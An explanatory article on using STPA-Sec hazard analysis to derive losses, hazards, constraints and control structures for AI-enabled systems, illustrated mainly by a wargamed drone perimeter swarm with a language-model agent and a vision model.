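# Using STPA-Sec to derive mission requirements and behavioural constraints for AI-enabled systems

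## What STPA-Sec is and the ideas it rests on

STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) is a method for finding how a system could cause a loss that its owners will not accept, and for deriving the rules that would prevent it. William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who works on the safety of software-controlled systems, published it in 2013. It is the security version of STPA, a hazard analysis method that the aviation, car and defence industries use widely, according to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026). A loss can be a death, a wrecked vehicle, a failed mission or a leaked secret. Analysts start with a short list of such losses, work down to the individual commands that could cause them, and consider attackers only near the end.

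The underlying theory helps explain that order, which looks odd to anyone who thinks of security as keeping attackers out. It is a theory of accidents and did not originally cover attackers.

### Losses in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers traditionally explain an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next, until somebody gets hurt. They therefore try to prevent accidents by making parts stronger, adding spares, or putting barriers between the links. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a tutorial for working engineers, lists the conditions this approach depends on. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole, there must be no feedback loops among them, and it must be enough to examine their interactions two at a time. These conditions roughly hold for a pressure tank, but usually not for a system full of software.

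*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) recounts an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water to a condenser that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor indicated low oil in a gearbox, the computer followed these requirements. But catalyst had just been added, and the computer had only started to increase the water flow. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

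No part failed, so a more reliable computer would still have frozen the controls. Redundancy can even make things worse. Leveson also cites flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software, in which every software problem found came from the extra code that managed the redundancy.

Her alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which is a theory of why losses happen, not a procedure. STAMP treats safety as an emergent property, which arises from how the parts interact and which no part has on its own. An engineer can state a valve's reliability, the probability that it meets its specification over time under given conditions, but can't say whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it is in. In STAMP, a loss happens when the interactions in a system violate a constraint (say, "the reactor never holds fresh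 catalyst without enough cooling") and no control enforces it. Broken parts are still one way a constraint can go unenforced.

STAMP also redefines risk in terms of how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than the probability and severity of failures. This definition does not give managers a single number for risk.

None of this depends on whether anybody meant harm. In one of the handbook's cases, on the border between safety and security, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device. It worked as its designers intended and no thief was involved, but the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

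### The control loop

STPA-Sec treats losses as the result of inadequate control, so the analyst models control as a loop. The rest of the method consists of asking questions about that loop.

A *controller* is a person, program, or trained model that gives commands to a *controlled process*, which may be a reactor, an aircraft, or a lower-level controller. These commands, called *control actions*, reach the process through actuators such as motors and valves. Sensors send back information, called *feedback*. The controller uses this feedback to maintain a *process model*, which represents the current state of the process. A program's process model may be a few variables, and engineers call a person's process model a mental model. A decision rule uses the process model to select the next control action.

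The controller acts on its model of the process, and that model can be wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the control loop to explain the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The descent software was the controller, and the spacecraft was the controlled process. The key control action was the command to shut down the engines, which is correct when the lander is on the ground. During the descent, the legs unfolded and shook, and the footpad sensors sent a touchdown signal. The process model changed to "landed" while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up, so the software shut down the engines and the lander fell. According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers expected these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. Perhaps nobody thought it necessary, since the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread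 the load on the processor.

People's process models go wrong in the same way. Before the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactors, could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and, in Leveson's account, nobody tested it again.

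Thomas also gives four conditions for control, which he takes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, some way to affect the process, some way to observe it, and a model of it. Thomas marks all four as potential targets for an adversary, which extends the theory of accidents to security with little change. Air-defence operators who mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one may fire on it, whether the identifying signal was lost by accident or forged by an enemy.

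Real systems have many such loops, stacked in layers. A flight crew commands an autopilot, which commands the control surfaces. Managers set procedures for the crew, and a regulator oversees the managers. The *control structure* is the diagram of the whole stack, with commands running down and feedback running up.

### From STPA to STPA-Sec

STPA turns the theory into four steps, which Leveson and Thomas set out in the handbook. Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by identifying the losses the stakeholders want to prevent and the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that would lead to those losses under worst-case conditions. They then draw the control structure, coarsely at first and in more detail later. In the third step, they go through the control actions and ask when each one would lead to a hazard. These cases are the *unsafe control actions*, and the analysts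 write a constraint to rule out each one. Finally, they identify *loss scenarios*, which explain how a controller could come to give an unsafe command or how a safe command could fail to take effect.

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, applied this to security with few additions. They started from the premise that security and safety professionals have the same job, preventing losses. Security analysis usually treats the threat as the cause of the loss. They focused instead on the structure that lets the system enter a vulnerable state, which the threat then exploits. A vulnerable state corresponds to a hazard in safety work. Young and Leveson also wanted operators and domain experts on the team alongside the security people, which makes sense if the first questions are about the mission rather than networks.

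STPA-Sec leaves the first three steps of STPA unchanged. In the fourth, analysts look for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. The change is small on paper, as Thomas's tutorial shows by reproducing both Leveson's 2012 checklist of what can go wrong around the control loop and Young's 2014 revision of it. In Young's version, feedback can be malformed as well as missing, communication with another controller can be unauthorized, and that other controller can be malicious.

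Leveson's 2026 paper lists security as one use of STPA, because the method does not distinguish intentional causes from unintentional ones. The separate name STPA-Sec is probably still useful as an instruction to security teams about the order of work, because they usually work in the opposite order.

### Losses first or threats first

The habit looks like this. A team lists the likely attackers with their motives and abilities, or takes a catalogue of known software flaws and checks which ones are present. It traces the routes that an attacker could take and puts barriers across them. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, call this tactics: it starts from threats, relies on technical controls, and assesses design choices that somebody has already made. What they call strategy starts from goals and losses, puts constraints on people and organisations as well as on machines,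 and guides the design choices before anyone makes them. Their own case is an AI data centre that has to withstand a hostile state. (The attacker is right there in the problem statement. Threats can come last in the analysis even when everyone knows perfectly well who the enemy is.)

STPA-Sec starts from losses rather than threats partly because the losses that would really matter to a mission are few and change little from year to year. Threats are numerous and constantly changing, and identifying them takes intelligence work that most engineering teams cannot do. Starting from threats also risks preparing for the wrong attacker. A defence against the most sophisticated attacker does not automatically stop a crude one, who may get in through a careless procedure or a gap in the requirements. A constraint such as "no weapon release without a human decision" covers insiders and software bugs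 as well as foreign hackers, provided that something enforces it.

In *Introduction to STPA‐Sec*, Fleming accepts that threat-first methods work well for ordinary IT software but finds them insufficient for cyber-physical systems, where computers act on the physical world. One reason he gives is that the computers cannot necessarily detect or counteract an attack on the physical side.

*Where to Start — the System or the Function?*, a blog post about computer security in nuclear power plants, makes a good argument for the other side. An attacker has to find and use a real vulnerability to cause a bad outcome, and defending against inconceivable attacks wastes effort. Judging which attacks are credible requires detailed knowledge of how the plant's digital equipment works, and a top-down analysis of functions will miss those details. For example, a control structure may well contain an arrow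 labelled "position report", but it will not contain the version number of the radio firmware that carries the report, even though the attacker may get in through that firmware.

When writing requirements for a new system, starting from losses is more or less the only option, because there is no firmware to scan for known flaws. For a system already in service, ignoring the catalogue of known flaws would be negligent, and Young and Leveson presented STPA-Sec as an addition to existing security methods. There is a little evidence that they work well together. *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems*, a 2019 MIT thesis, combined STPA-Sec with attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it. Applied to the interaction between a mining shovel and a haul truck, the combination did better than any single method from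 SAE J3061, the car industry's cybersecurity guidebook, in the number and quality of threats it identified. This is only one application, and it doesn't show how much STPA-Sec contributed to the result.

### Learned components

From here on, an AI-enabled system is one in which a *learned component* performs at least one function that matters to the mission. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a vision model that detects people in camera images, an autopilot trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), or an agent that runs on a language model.

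In the English reactor, the fatal rule was there to read. Anyone who looked at "on a fault, leave the controls as they are" and asked "what if the catalyst has just gone in?" could have found the problem on paper. A vision model has no such rule to look at. Its developers choose the training examples, the structure of the network and a measure of success, and then an optimisation procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the outputs score well on the examples. A specification can still say "detect people within 50 metres of the fence". But no line of code corresponds to "person", and the examples cover only a sliver of the scenes that the camera will meet. What the model will do with a crouching figure in fog is something that people mostly learn by trying it. (An attacker who can tamper with the examples or the images has further options.)

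This problem is partly an old one. Leveson warned in 2004 that it is quite easy to build software whose behaviour nobody can determine for all conditions. With learned components, though, the chain-of-failures approach does not work at all. A failure is a departure from specified behaviour, and analysts cannot list the departures if the specification does not define the right output for each input. *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec*, a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, started from the same difficulty, that such systems can fail dangerously without anything having broken. STAMP does not depend on finding a broken part. An analyst can ask which commands would be dangerous, and in which situations, without knowing how the component arrives at them. Explaining *why* the component might give such a command is much harder.

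### A standard that contracts can cite

SAE International, a standards body with roots in the car industry, issued its *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* on 25 March 2025. The 42-page document, which engineers cite as J3307, standardises the terminology, steps, flow of activities and deliverables of an STPA. Before that, a customer could write "the contractor shall perform an STPA" into a contract, but no industry-wide standard defined what counted as performing one.

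Vernacchia (2025), who chaired the SAE task force, explains in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that each of STPA's four steps divides into sub-steps, each with objectives, general activities and required work products that the analysts must document. A customer can therefore name each product in a contract and check whether it exists. The standard, J3307, covers what an analysis has to contain, and a companion document, J3187, gives recommended practice on how to do it. SAE expects organisations to use the standard to meet contractual or regulatory requirements, including those for system security engineering, and gives a government contract that mandates STPA as one example.

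An STPA analysis can be poor even when its paperwork is complete. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) draws lessons from auditing a government STPA effort and advises customers on high-consequence projects to require certified practitioners, an implementation plan and formal sign-off by the lead STPA engineer. SAE's summary of the standard describes the analysis of safety-critical products and does not mention STPA-Sec, so customers who want the loss scenarios to include deliberate attacks would do well to write that into the contract too.

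## From the mission to losses, hazards and system-level constraints

In the first step of an STPA-Sec analysis, analysts write perhaps two pages setting out the system's purpose, the losses its owners will not accept, the system states that lead to those losses, and the constraints that must hold to keep the system out of those states. Every later result traces back to one of these entries, so if a loss is left out, nobody will look for ways to prevent it.

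### The mission and what it can lose

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In the scenario, a swarm of drones watches the perimeter of a military base, and one operator supervises the whole swarm. The operator states an intent, an AI agent built on a language model turns it into missions for the drones, and a vision model searches the sensor data for intruders. A defending team applied STPA-Sec to the swarm while an attacking team planned ways to defeat it.

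The analysis starts with a sentence stating the system's purpose. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) gives one for a reconnaissance drone, covering what the system does, by what means, and what larger purpose it serves. The drone gathers and passes on information, by taking images while circling over an area, to support a commander's activities there. Following this pattern, the swarm is a system to detect and report intruders at the perimeter, by means of drones under one operator's supervision, to contribute to the defence of the base. The larger purpose is easy to leave out, but without it, a swarm that reported every intruder twenty minutes late would fit the description while leaving the base undefended.

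A system's purpose also affects how much protection it needs. Carter and colleagues compare a self-driving vehicle on a highway with one that collects produce on a farm, where far fewer people could be hurt. They conclude that a team may ignore a vulnerability that does not affect the mission's outcome. This is reasonable only if the list of losses is complete, because a flaw that does not affect the mission may still leak secrets.

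To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values or wants to achieve, and turning each answer into a loss. The defending team arrived at four:

- L-1: loss of life, or injury
- L-2: loss of equipment or property
- L-3: loss of the mission, which is to defend the base
- L-4: loss of sensitive information

A loss can be any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, including one that depends on things the designers do not control. It should not mention a component or a cause, so "death from a drone collision" would be a mistake. Leveson and Thomas also want analysts to write down what they deliberately leave out. For example, the swarm's cameras might well film people who live outside the fence, but the four losses do not cover those people's privacy. A team could defend that omission but should record it.

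Stakeholders can also rank the losses. Every later finding traces back to at least one loss, so the team can use the ranking to sort the findings by importance. The attacking team listed the same four losses in a different order, with sensitive information first, base defence second and human life third.

### The War Room

Security analysts cannot produce this list alone, because they don't know what the commander will do with the drone's pictures. Carter and colleagues get this knowledge from a structured meeting they call the War Room. They contrast it with the original STPA-Sec, which they describe as something analysts do on their own. That description is a little unfair to Young and Leveson, who wanted operators and domain experts on the team, but the War Room does provide a procedure for involving them.

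For a military system, Carter and colleagues would invite designers, commanders, operators and maintenance technicians. *MISSION AWARE* (Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues, 2017), by much the same group, adds the mission's owner, specialists in attacks, and people who know what the system costs to buy. The analysts lead the discussion. They first check that they understand the system's architecture and purpose, then collect the mission's goals, success criteria and possible reasons for failure, and ask the planners which outcomes would be unacceptable.

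They then challenge people's routines by asking what the operator would do if the drone lost some function in the middle of the mission. The answers show whether people could work around the loss and which functions are essential to the mission.

Carter and colleagues tried this on a small drone that films an area before or during another operation. Two commanders, two system designers and one analyst took part, though Bakirtzis and colleagues describe groups "acting as" commanders, designers and analysts, so some participants may have been playing a role. The commanders counted the mission as a success if they received a clear, continuous video of the area, whatever it showed, and as a failure if the mission did not detect a real threat. A clear video in which nobody notices an ambush would count as both a success and a failure, so an analyst who hears two such answers should ask which one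 the commanders mean.

The "what if" questions produced information that a wiring diagram doesn't contain. The commanders said that if the video failed, the mission would fail and they would have to get the information another way, perhaps by sending in soldiers. The designers said that if GPS failed, the inertial navigation system would take over, and the mission would suffer but might not fail. Bakirtzis and colleagues still treat GPS as critical alongside the camera because someone has to link each picture to a place, though how much GPS matters depends on what the pictures are for.

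The meeting supplied the model with its mission statement and with three losses in order of priority:

1. loss of people or equipment because information is wrong or missing
2. loss of classified or sensitive technology or knowledge
3. loss of valuable equipment, personnel or civilians because the drone goes out of control

The loss of the drone mattered little because it was small and contained little secret information. A designer working alone might easily have ranked it among the most serious losses.

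The analysts then identified the hazards of missing information, wrong information, and loss of control over an unacceptable area, and described the worst environment for each. Loss of control is worst when the drone comes down in enemy territory with minimal damage, because the enemy can then study it. Given these priorities, Carter and colleagues concluded that the integrity of the video feed should receive the most protection.

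The commanders' list breaks the rule against naming causes. Its top and bottom losses both include deaths and differ only in the cause. Read literally, the list treats the death of a soldier because of bad information as a more serious loss than the death of a civilian hit by a falling drone. The commanders may have meant that, but it looks more like an accident of wording. The swarm team's L-1 avoids the problem by covering any death, whatever the cause.

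Carter and colleagues argue for the meeting but did not test it by running the same analysis without it, and they accept that "what if" questions are not exhaustive. Comer and Young's experience with their own AI data centre project gives some practical support for the meeting. They found that they could refine a generic design accurately only with help from subject-matter experts, and that a team needs a facilitator once it departs far from the standard steps.

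### What counts as a hazard

A loss can depend on things that nobody on the project controls. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, people may die if the plant releases radioactive material, a city lies nearby, and the wind blows towards it. The engineers can't control the wind, and perhaps not the city's location, but they can control the release. The hazard is therefore "the plant releases dangerous materials".

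So the team has to decide where the system ends before it can write any hazards. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. For the swarm, that would include the drones, the agent, the vision model, the operator, and the screens and procedures the designers provide. Intruders and fog would be outside the boundary.

A well-formed hazard then has to pass three tests:

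- It describes a state of the system as a whole, not a fault in one part and not a condition of the environment.
- It leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, though not necessarily every time.
- The team wants to prevent it altogether. "Aircraft in flight" can end in a loss, but nobody would build an aircraft in order to prevent it.

Carter and colleagues give "friendly forces are within the targeting area" as a hazard for an armed drone, but it fails these tests because the troops' location is a fact about the environment. A better wording is "the drone aims a weapon at an area that contains friendly forces", which describes system behaviour that the designers can influence.

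STPA-Sec defines hazards at the level of the whole system. A team that works with AI is likely to write something narrower for the swarm, such as "The vision model classifies an intruder as a friendly soldier." This is a real danger, but it describes only one way that one component can be wrong. An intruder can also get through because the drones have flown off to investigate something else, because an alert never arrives, or because the operator is busy with forty other alerts. If the hazard list mentions only misclassification, the team will probably work on a better classifier and never examine these other causes.

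The corrected version reads, "The system does not detect hostile activity at the perimeter [L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4]." It follows the handbook's template of the system, the condition to prevent, and the losses it can lead to. The misclassification reappears in the fourth step as one of several causes.

Leveson and Thomas also warn that engineers who know older methods tend to write hazards as departures from specified behaviour. An aircraft can meet its specification and still fly into a mountain, so hazards written this way can miss dangerous states that the specification allows.

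They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because a statement such as "The swarm behaves unsafely" doesn't specify what makes the behaviour unsafe. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards probably contains detail that belongs at a lower level of the analysis.

### The swarm's hazards and constraints

The defending team listed seven hazards but missed an eighth, a drone that becomes uncontrollable, which the attacking team found. Neither team needed to know how the swarm was built to identify hazards, since hazards at this level do not depend on the implementation.

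The analyst derives a system-level constraint by inverting a hazard, which turns a condition to prevent into one to enforce. Walsh and colleagues list the hazards but do not number them, link them to losses or write constraints for them. The table adds all three, following the handbook's templates, so the links and constraints are illustrations and not the team's own work.

| Hazard | Losses | System-level constraint |
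|---|---|---|
| H-1: A drone comes too close to another object in flight | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-1: Drones must keep a minimum separation from other objects in flight |
| H-2: A drone comes too close to terrain | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-2: Drones must keep a minimum separation from terrain |
| H-3: The system detects hostile activity where there is none | L-1, L-3 | SC-3: The system must not report hostile activity where there is none |
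| H-4: The system does not detect hostile activity | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 | SC-4: The system must detect hostile activity at the perimeter in time for the base to respond |
| H-5: The system transmits information on an unsecured channel | L-3, L-4 | SC-5: The system must transmit mission information only on secured channels |
| H-6: The system releases information to an unauthorised party | L-3, L-4 | SC-6: The system must release information only to authorised parties |
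| H-7: An adversary captures a drone | L-2, L-3, L-4 | SC-7: The system must keep its drones out of an adversary's hands |
| H-8: A drone becomes uncontrollable | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 | SC-8: Every drone must remain controllable throughout its flight |

Some of these links hold only in a worst-case environment. A false detection (H-3) can lead to a death if armed guards rush out and meet a frightened electrician. Leaked information (H-6) can make the mission fail if it includes the patrol routes, because an intruder then knows where the gaps are. An uncontrollable drone (H-8) can hit somebody, or drift over the fence and land where an adversary picks it up, in which case H-7 follows.

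A strict reviewer would probably merge H-5 into H-6, because an unsecured channel is one way for information to reach the wrong people and so looks more like a cause than a hazard. But keeping H-5 separate does little harm in a list of eight.

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint meant to prevent it. The team also needs constraints for when prevention fails, which Leveson and Thomas write in the form "if the hazard occurs, then ...". For the swarm, one might be that if an adversary captures a drone, the system must detect the capture and prevent the adversary from extracting sensitive information. Another might be that if a drone becomes uncontrollable, the system must detect this and prevent injury to people below.

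These constraints do not specify solutions such as encryption, a parachute or a collision-avoidance unit. Leveson and Thomas leave them out because a team that picks a solution this early may overlook a better one. For instance, the swarm could satisfy the constraint on captured drones by encrypting their stored data or by storing no data on them.

The constraints are still too general to build from. In a large project, the team can refine a hazard by asking what must be controlled to prevent it. The handbook does this for an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground. The crew has to control deceleration, acceleration and steering, so one sub-hazard is insufficient deceleration after landing. The matching constraint sets a time limit in seconds and a rate for deceleration, but the handbook leaves both values "TBD" (to be determined).

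The same question splits H-4 into three parts. Somebody or something has to control where the cameras point, how the system tells intruders from staff, and how quickly an alert reaches the operator. The sub-hazard for the cameras might be "a stretch of the perimeter goes unobserved by any drone for longer than *T* seconds". Its constraint is that drones must observe every stretch at least once every *T* seconds. To choose *T*, the team has to know how fast a person can cross the fence, and it again has to ask the people who guard the base.

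### Missed intruders against false alerts

SC-3 forbids false reports and SC-4 forbids missed intruders. A perfect detector would satisfy both. A vision model typically gives each sighting a score, and the system raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more intruders but also flags more cooks and electricians. With a given detector, the team can therefore reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

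The trade-off between false alerts and missed intruders can be steep, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the cameras pick out 2,000 people a day, nearly all of them staff. A low threshold wrongly flags 1 in 100 staff and misses 1 in 50 intruders, while a high threshold wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 staff and misses 1 in 10 intruders. The operator then gets about 20 false alerts a day at the low threshold and 2 at the high one, a difference of 6,570 a year. If ten intruders try the fence each year, the low threshold catches 0.8 more of them on average, so there are about 8,200 extra false alerts for each additional intruder caught. If only one intruder tries each year, that figure rises to about 82,000.

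This assumes that the operator reads the five-thousandth alert as carefully as the first, which people don't do. An adversary can exploit this, and one of the attacking team's plans was to overwhelm the operator with alerts from across the swarm.

Whether catching one more intruder is worth 8,200 false alerts depends on what the fence protects, what an alert sets off, and how often people are likely to try to get in. A false alert does little harm if it only sends another drone for a second look, but if it sends out an armed patrol, it takes guards away from somewhere else and may get somebody shot. Engineers can find out some of this by asking, but only the mission's owners have the authority to decide how many missed intruders the base will accept in exchange for fewer false alerts, and they answer for the result.

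Engineers can make the choice of threshold easier. The defending team planned to put machine-readable tags on friendly forces, which should reduce false alerts without raising the threshold. The system still needs a threshold, though, and if the owners do not choose it, a developer will. The developer may well pick the value that gives the highest accuracy on a test set, but accuracy counts a missed saboteur and a wrongly flagged cook as equal errors, which nobody who runs a base would do.

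*Security Engineering* (Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical weapon with the same conflict and higher stakes. About 50 remote-controlled land mines guard a field of 5 to 10 acres. The designers worry equally about detonating a mine when harmless people wander in and failing to detonate one when an adversary crosses. A command centre decides when the weapon is switched on and tells the operator when an attack is more likely, and the operator decides whether to fire. The owners can therefore adjust the balance between these two risks from day to day without changing the software.

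Comer and Young's data centre also involved trade-offs between mission and protection. The resulting design accepts intermittent availability, fixed software with no networking, and very few people on site. Each gives up something users would normally expect. Looking at what the users needed in context settled some of the security debates. Comer and Young advise executives to agree on the strategy early, which they say resolves such tensions and can take two days instead of two months.

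In the swarm analysis, the owners' decision belongs next to SC-3 and SC-4, along with the assumptions behind it about how often intruders come and what an alert triggers. If the base later stores something more valuable, or an armed patrol replaces the second drone, the owners will need to decide again.

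## Modelling the control structure when a component is learned

The first step produces a list of constraints but does not assign responsibility for enforcing them. Analysts do that in the second step by drawing the control structure, a diagram of commands and feedback. A trained model can appear in this diagram as a source of information, a controller that gives commands, or an adviser to a person. The model's position affects which of its errors analysts find in the later steps, and when they find them.

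### How analysts draw the diagram

Leveson and Thomas arrange the control structure diagram by authority, with the controller that has the widest authority at the top and the physical process at the bottom. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Horizontal arrows can show other information, such as messages between two controllers of equal rank.

Each constraint from the first step becomes a responsibility of one or more controllers, and that responsibility determines which control actions and feedback a controller needs. In the handbook's example, uneven braking must not make an aircraft lose directional control, so the brake control unit is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid. It can do this only if its process model represents whether the aircraft is skidding, which it can determine from the wheel speeds. Working backwards like this, analysts can find missing feedback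 before anyone chooses a sensor.

The diagram shows functions rather than hardware. A remote pilot's command may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a transmitter and a satellite, but the first version of the diagram needs only one arrow labelled "flight commands". The arrow means only that the designers have provided, or will provide, a way to send such commands. The pilot may still fail to send the right one in time, or the aircraft may not carry it out.

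A command comes from a controller that has authority over the recipient and is pursuing a goal. Feedback can also make something happen, so beginners sometimes draw it as a command. For example, a high temperature reading can make a controller turn on a fan, and a pilot who declares an emergency can make air traffic control respond.

### The swarm's diagram

Walsh and colleagues draw the perimeter swarm as seven boxes: the operator, the agent, a tool server, the flight control system, the vision model, the sensors and, at the bottom, the process itself, which is the drones' flight and surveillance. A tool server is a program that gives a language-model agent functions to call, such as one that sends a drone to a given place. The table follows the most natural reading of the arrow labels.

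| Controller | Commands it sends down | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Intent, to the agent | System status and alerts |
| Agent | Mission commands, through the tool server to the flight control system | Position and status of the drones; detections |
| Flight control system | Kinematic commands, which set how the drones move | Position and status |

The sensors and the vision model form a side path. The sensors pass data to the vision model, and the model passes its detections up to the mission management software.

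The team has to decide how to model the tool server. If it only relays the agent's calls, it is part of an arrow, like the satellite in the remote pilot's case. If it can refuse a call, such as one that would send a drone outside the base, it is a controller with its own responsibility and needs enough feedback to judge the call.

The responsibilities also help to test the labels. One refined constraint required the swarm's drones to observe every stretch of the perimeter at least once every *T* seconds. This responsibility falls most naturally to the agent, which therefore has to track when a drone last observed each stretch. "Position and status" may not be enough for that, because a drone can be in the right place with its camera pointing the wrong way. Leveson and Thomas advise against vague labels such as "status", and a label like "stretches observed, with times" would show whether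 the agent gets what it needs.

The attacking team worked without full knowledge of the defenders' design. It inferred five responsibilities from what any such swarm would have to do: decide on a mission plan, avoid obstacles and other aircraft, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone stable and on its route, and recognise and remember anything reportable. All five existed in the defenders' system, so keeping the diagram secret would probably not protect the swarm much, at least at this level of detail.

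### The vision model in the feedback path

The vision model gives no commands, so the analysts pass over it in the third step, when they go through the commands one by one. The part of the swarm that people worry about most may therefore be missing from that step's results. It comes up in the fourth step, when the analysts look for causes. If the agent leaves every drone on its route while somebody cuts the fence, they attribute the missing command to the agent and identify a missed detection by the vision model as one possible cause.

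This order ties each perception error to the commands it could affect. If a model labels a van as a truck, the team can ignore the error unless some command depends on the difference. But a team that runs out of time after the third step will not have examined the vision model.

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, analysed a system of this kind in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023). The design uses a neural network to pick out faint targets in infrared images, to help people track objects in space. The network processes each image independently, without using earlier images or external commands. Because there was so little control to examine and the design was still at the concept stage, the analysts concentrated on technical faults in the architecture.

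They found that the developers would need tools to analyse the images and the statistics from the monitors on the network's input and output. These monitors also need training or tuning, so they can be badly tuned in the same way as the network they are meant to check.

### Agents and learned pilots

When a learned component gives the commands, the third step applies to it directly. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed a reinforcement-learning program that sets insulin doses for an artificial pancreas with no person in the loop. An analyst can ask when giving a dose would be dangerous and when withholding one would be. The swarm's agent is similar, because its mission commands are few enough to list and a person can understand them.

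A learned pilot is harder to analyse because it maps sensor readings straight to a continuous stream of small control inputs, which nobody can go through one by one. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by replacing the control structure with a division of the mission into phases. For a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest, the phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The analysis then treats "obstacle avoidance" as if it were a single command, which could be unsafe if it is missing near a tree, given when there is no obstacle, given too late, or too weak.

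To find out whether these things happen, they flew the simulated drone past obstacles. With one tree and no wind, all 20 flights succeeded, but the drone still came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres that its constraints allowed. A success rate alone would have hidden this. With a cluster of three trees, 90% of flights succeeded. Wind made a larger difference:

| Wind speed | Flights past the obstacle that succeeded |
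|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the pilot is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles like those in training. This seems too generous, because the drone had already broken its separation constraint in still air and 20 flights is a small sample. A pilot that fails one flight in seven would still complete 20 in a row about one time in twenty.

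Dividing the mission into phases also leaves out everyone above the drone in the control hierarchy. A wind limit of 4.5 m/s works only if a person or program measures the wind and has the authority to keep the drone on the ground. An ordinary control structure diagram would have a box for that controller, so a missing one would be easy to notice. A team with a learned pilot probably needs both the phases, to describe the pilot's behaviour, and the diagram, to show who or what decides whether the drone flies.

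### Advice, and who may ignore it

Many learned components only advise. Rismani and colleagues also studied a model, under development in the Netherlands, that estimates how likely a premature baby is to develop sepsis. It alerts a clinician before anyone suspects sepsis, and the clinician decides what to do. The alert is feedback if clinicians are free to ignore it, but it is a control action if the hospital requires them to act on it, because it then constrains their decisions. Whether the software belongs below or above the clinician in the control structure can therefore vary between hospitals.

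The swarm's alerts raise the same question. Walsh and colleagues' diagram shows them as information for the operator, which makes them feedback. But their list of unsafe control actions includes "Drone does not issue alert when unidentified individual is present", which treats the alert as a command. The mismatch is probably harmless as long as the team does the fourth step of the analysis. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will skip it in the third step, but will find the same problems in the fourth by asking what happens when feedback is missing or late.

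When a person makes the decision, the analysis has to cover the person's commands as well as the model's outputs, so that it can find errors that testing the model alone would not reveal. For example, a clinician who does not understand why an alarm sounded may order the wrong test even though the alarm was right. The BSides Las Vegas talk on military AI gives other examples from a decision-support system, including outputs that reach users without validation, feedback that arrives too late for an urgent decision, and an interface that erodes operators' trust.

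An analysis of an advisory system can easily leave out the person who receives the advice. In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, a talk from the Software Engineering Institute, Schulker (2024) considers a system that answers staff officers' questions about military planning orders, each more than 100 pages long. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, a retrieval agent uses them to find relevant records, and a language model writes the answer. The loss to be prevented is a planning decision based on faulty information.

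Schulker lists 17 unsafe control actions, such as "Retrieval agent provides records too late". Most describe faulty information rather than commands in the handbook's sense, and only one is about what a person does, namely failing to oversee the outputs. The list omits the planner's decision, so it would not cover an officer who asks about the wrong order and gets a correct answer, although the resulting plan could be just as bad.

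The list was still useful for assessing the available ways of measuring language models. Schulker found that some classes of metric had nothing to do with the losses, and that the research literature offered no help in measuring the cyber and information security risks, such as access by unauthorised people. Researchers have built many security tests for language models since that comparison in January 2024, but a team can repeat it with current tests.

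### The slower loop

Developers set the vision model's alert threshold and decide what it learns to recognise, before the first flight and again at every update. The swarm's diagram includes no commands for either task. They form a second control loop, in which the developers are the controller and the model is the controlled process. The developers' commands are their choices of training data, training objective (the score that training is meant to improve) and threshold, and their decisions to release or withdraw a version. Their feedback consists of test results and reports from the field.

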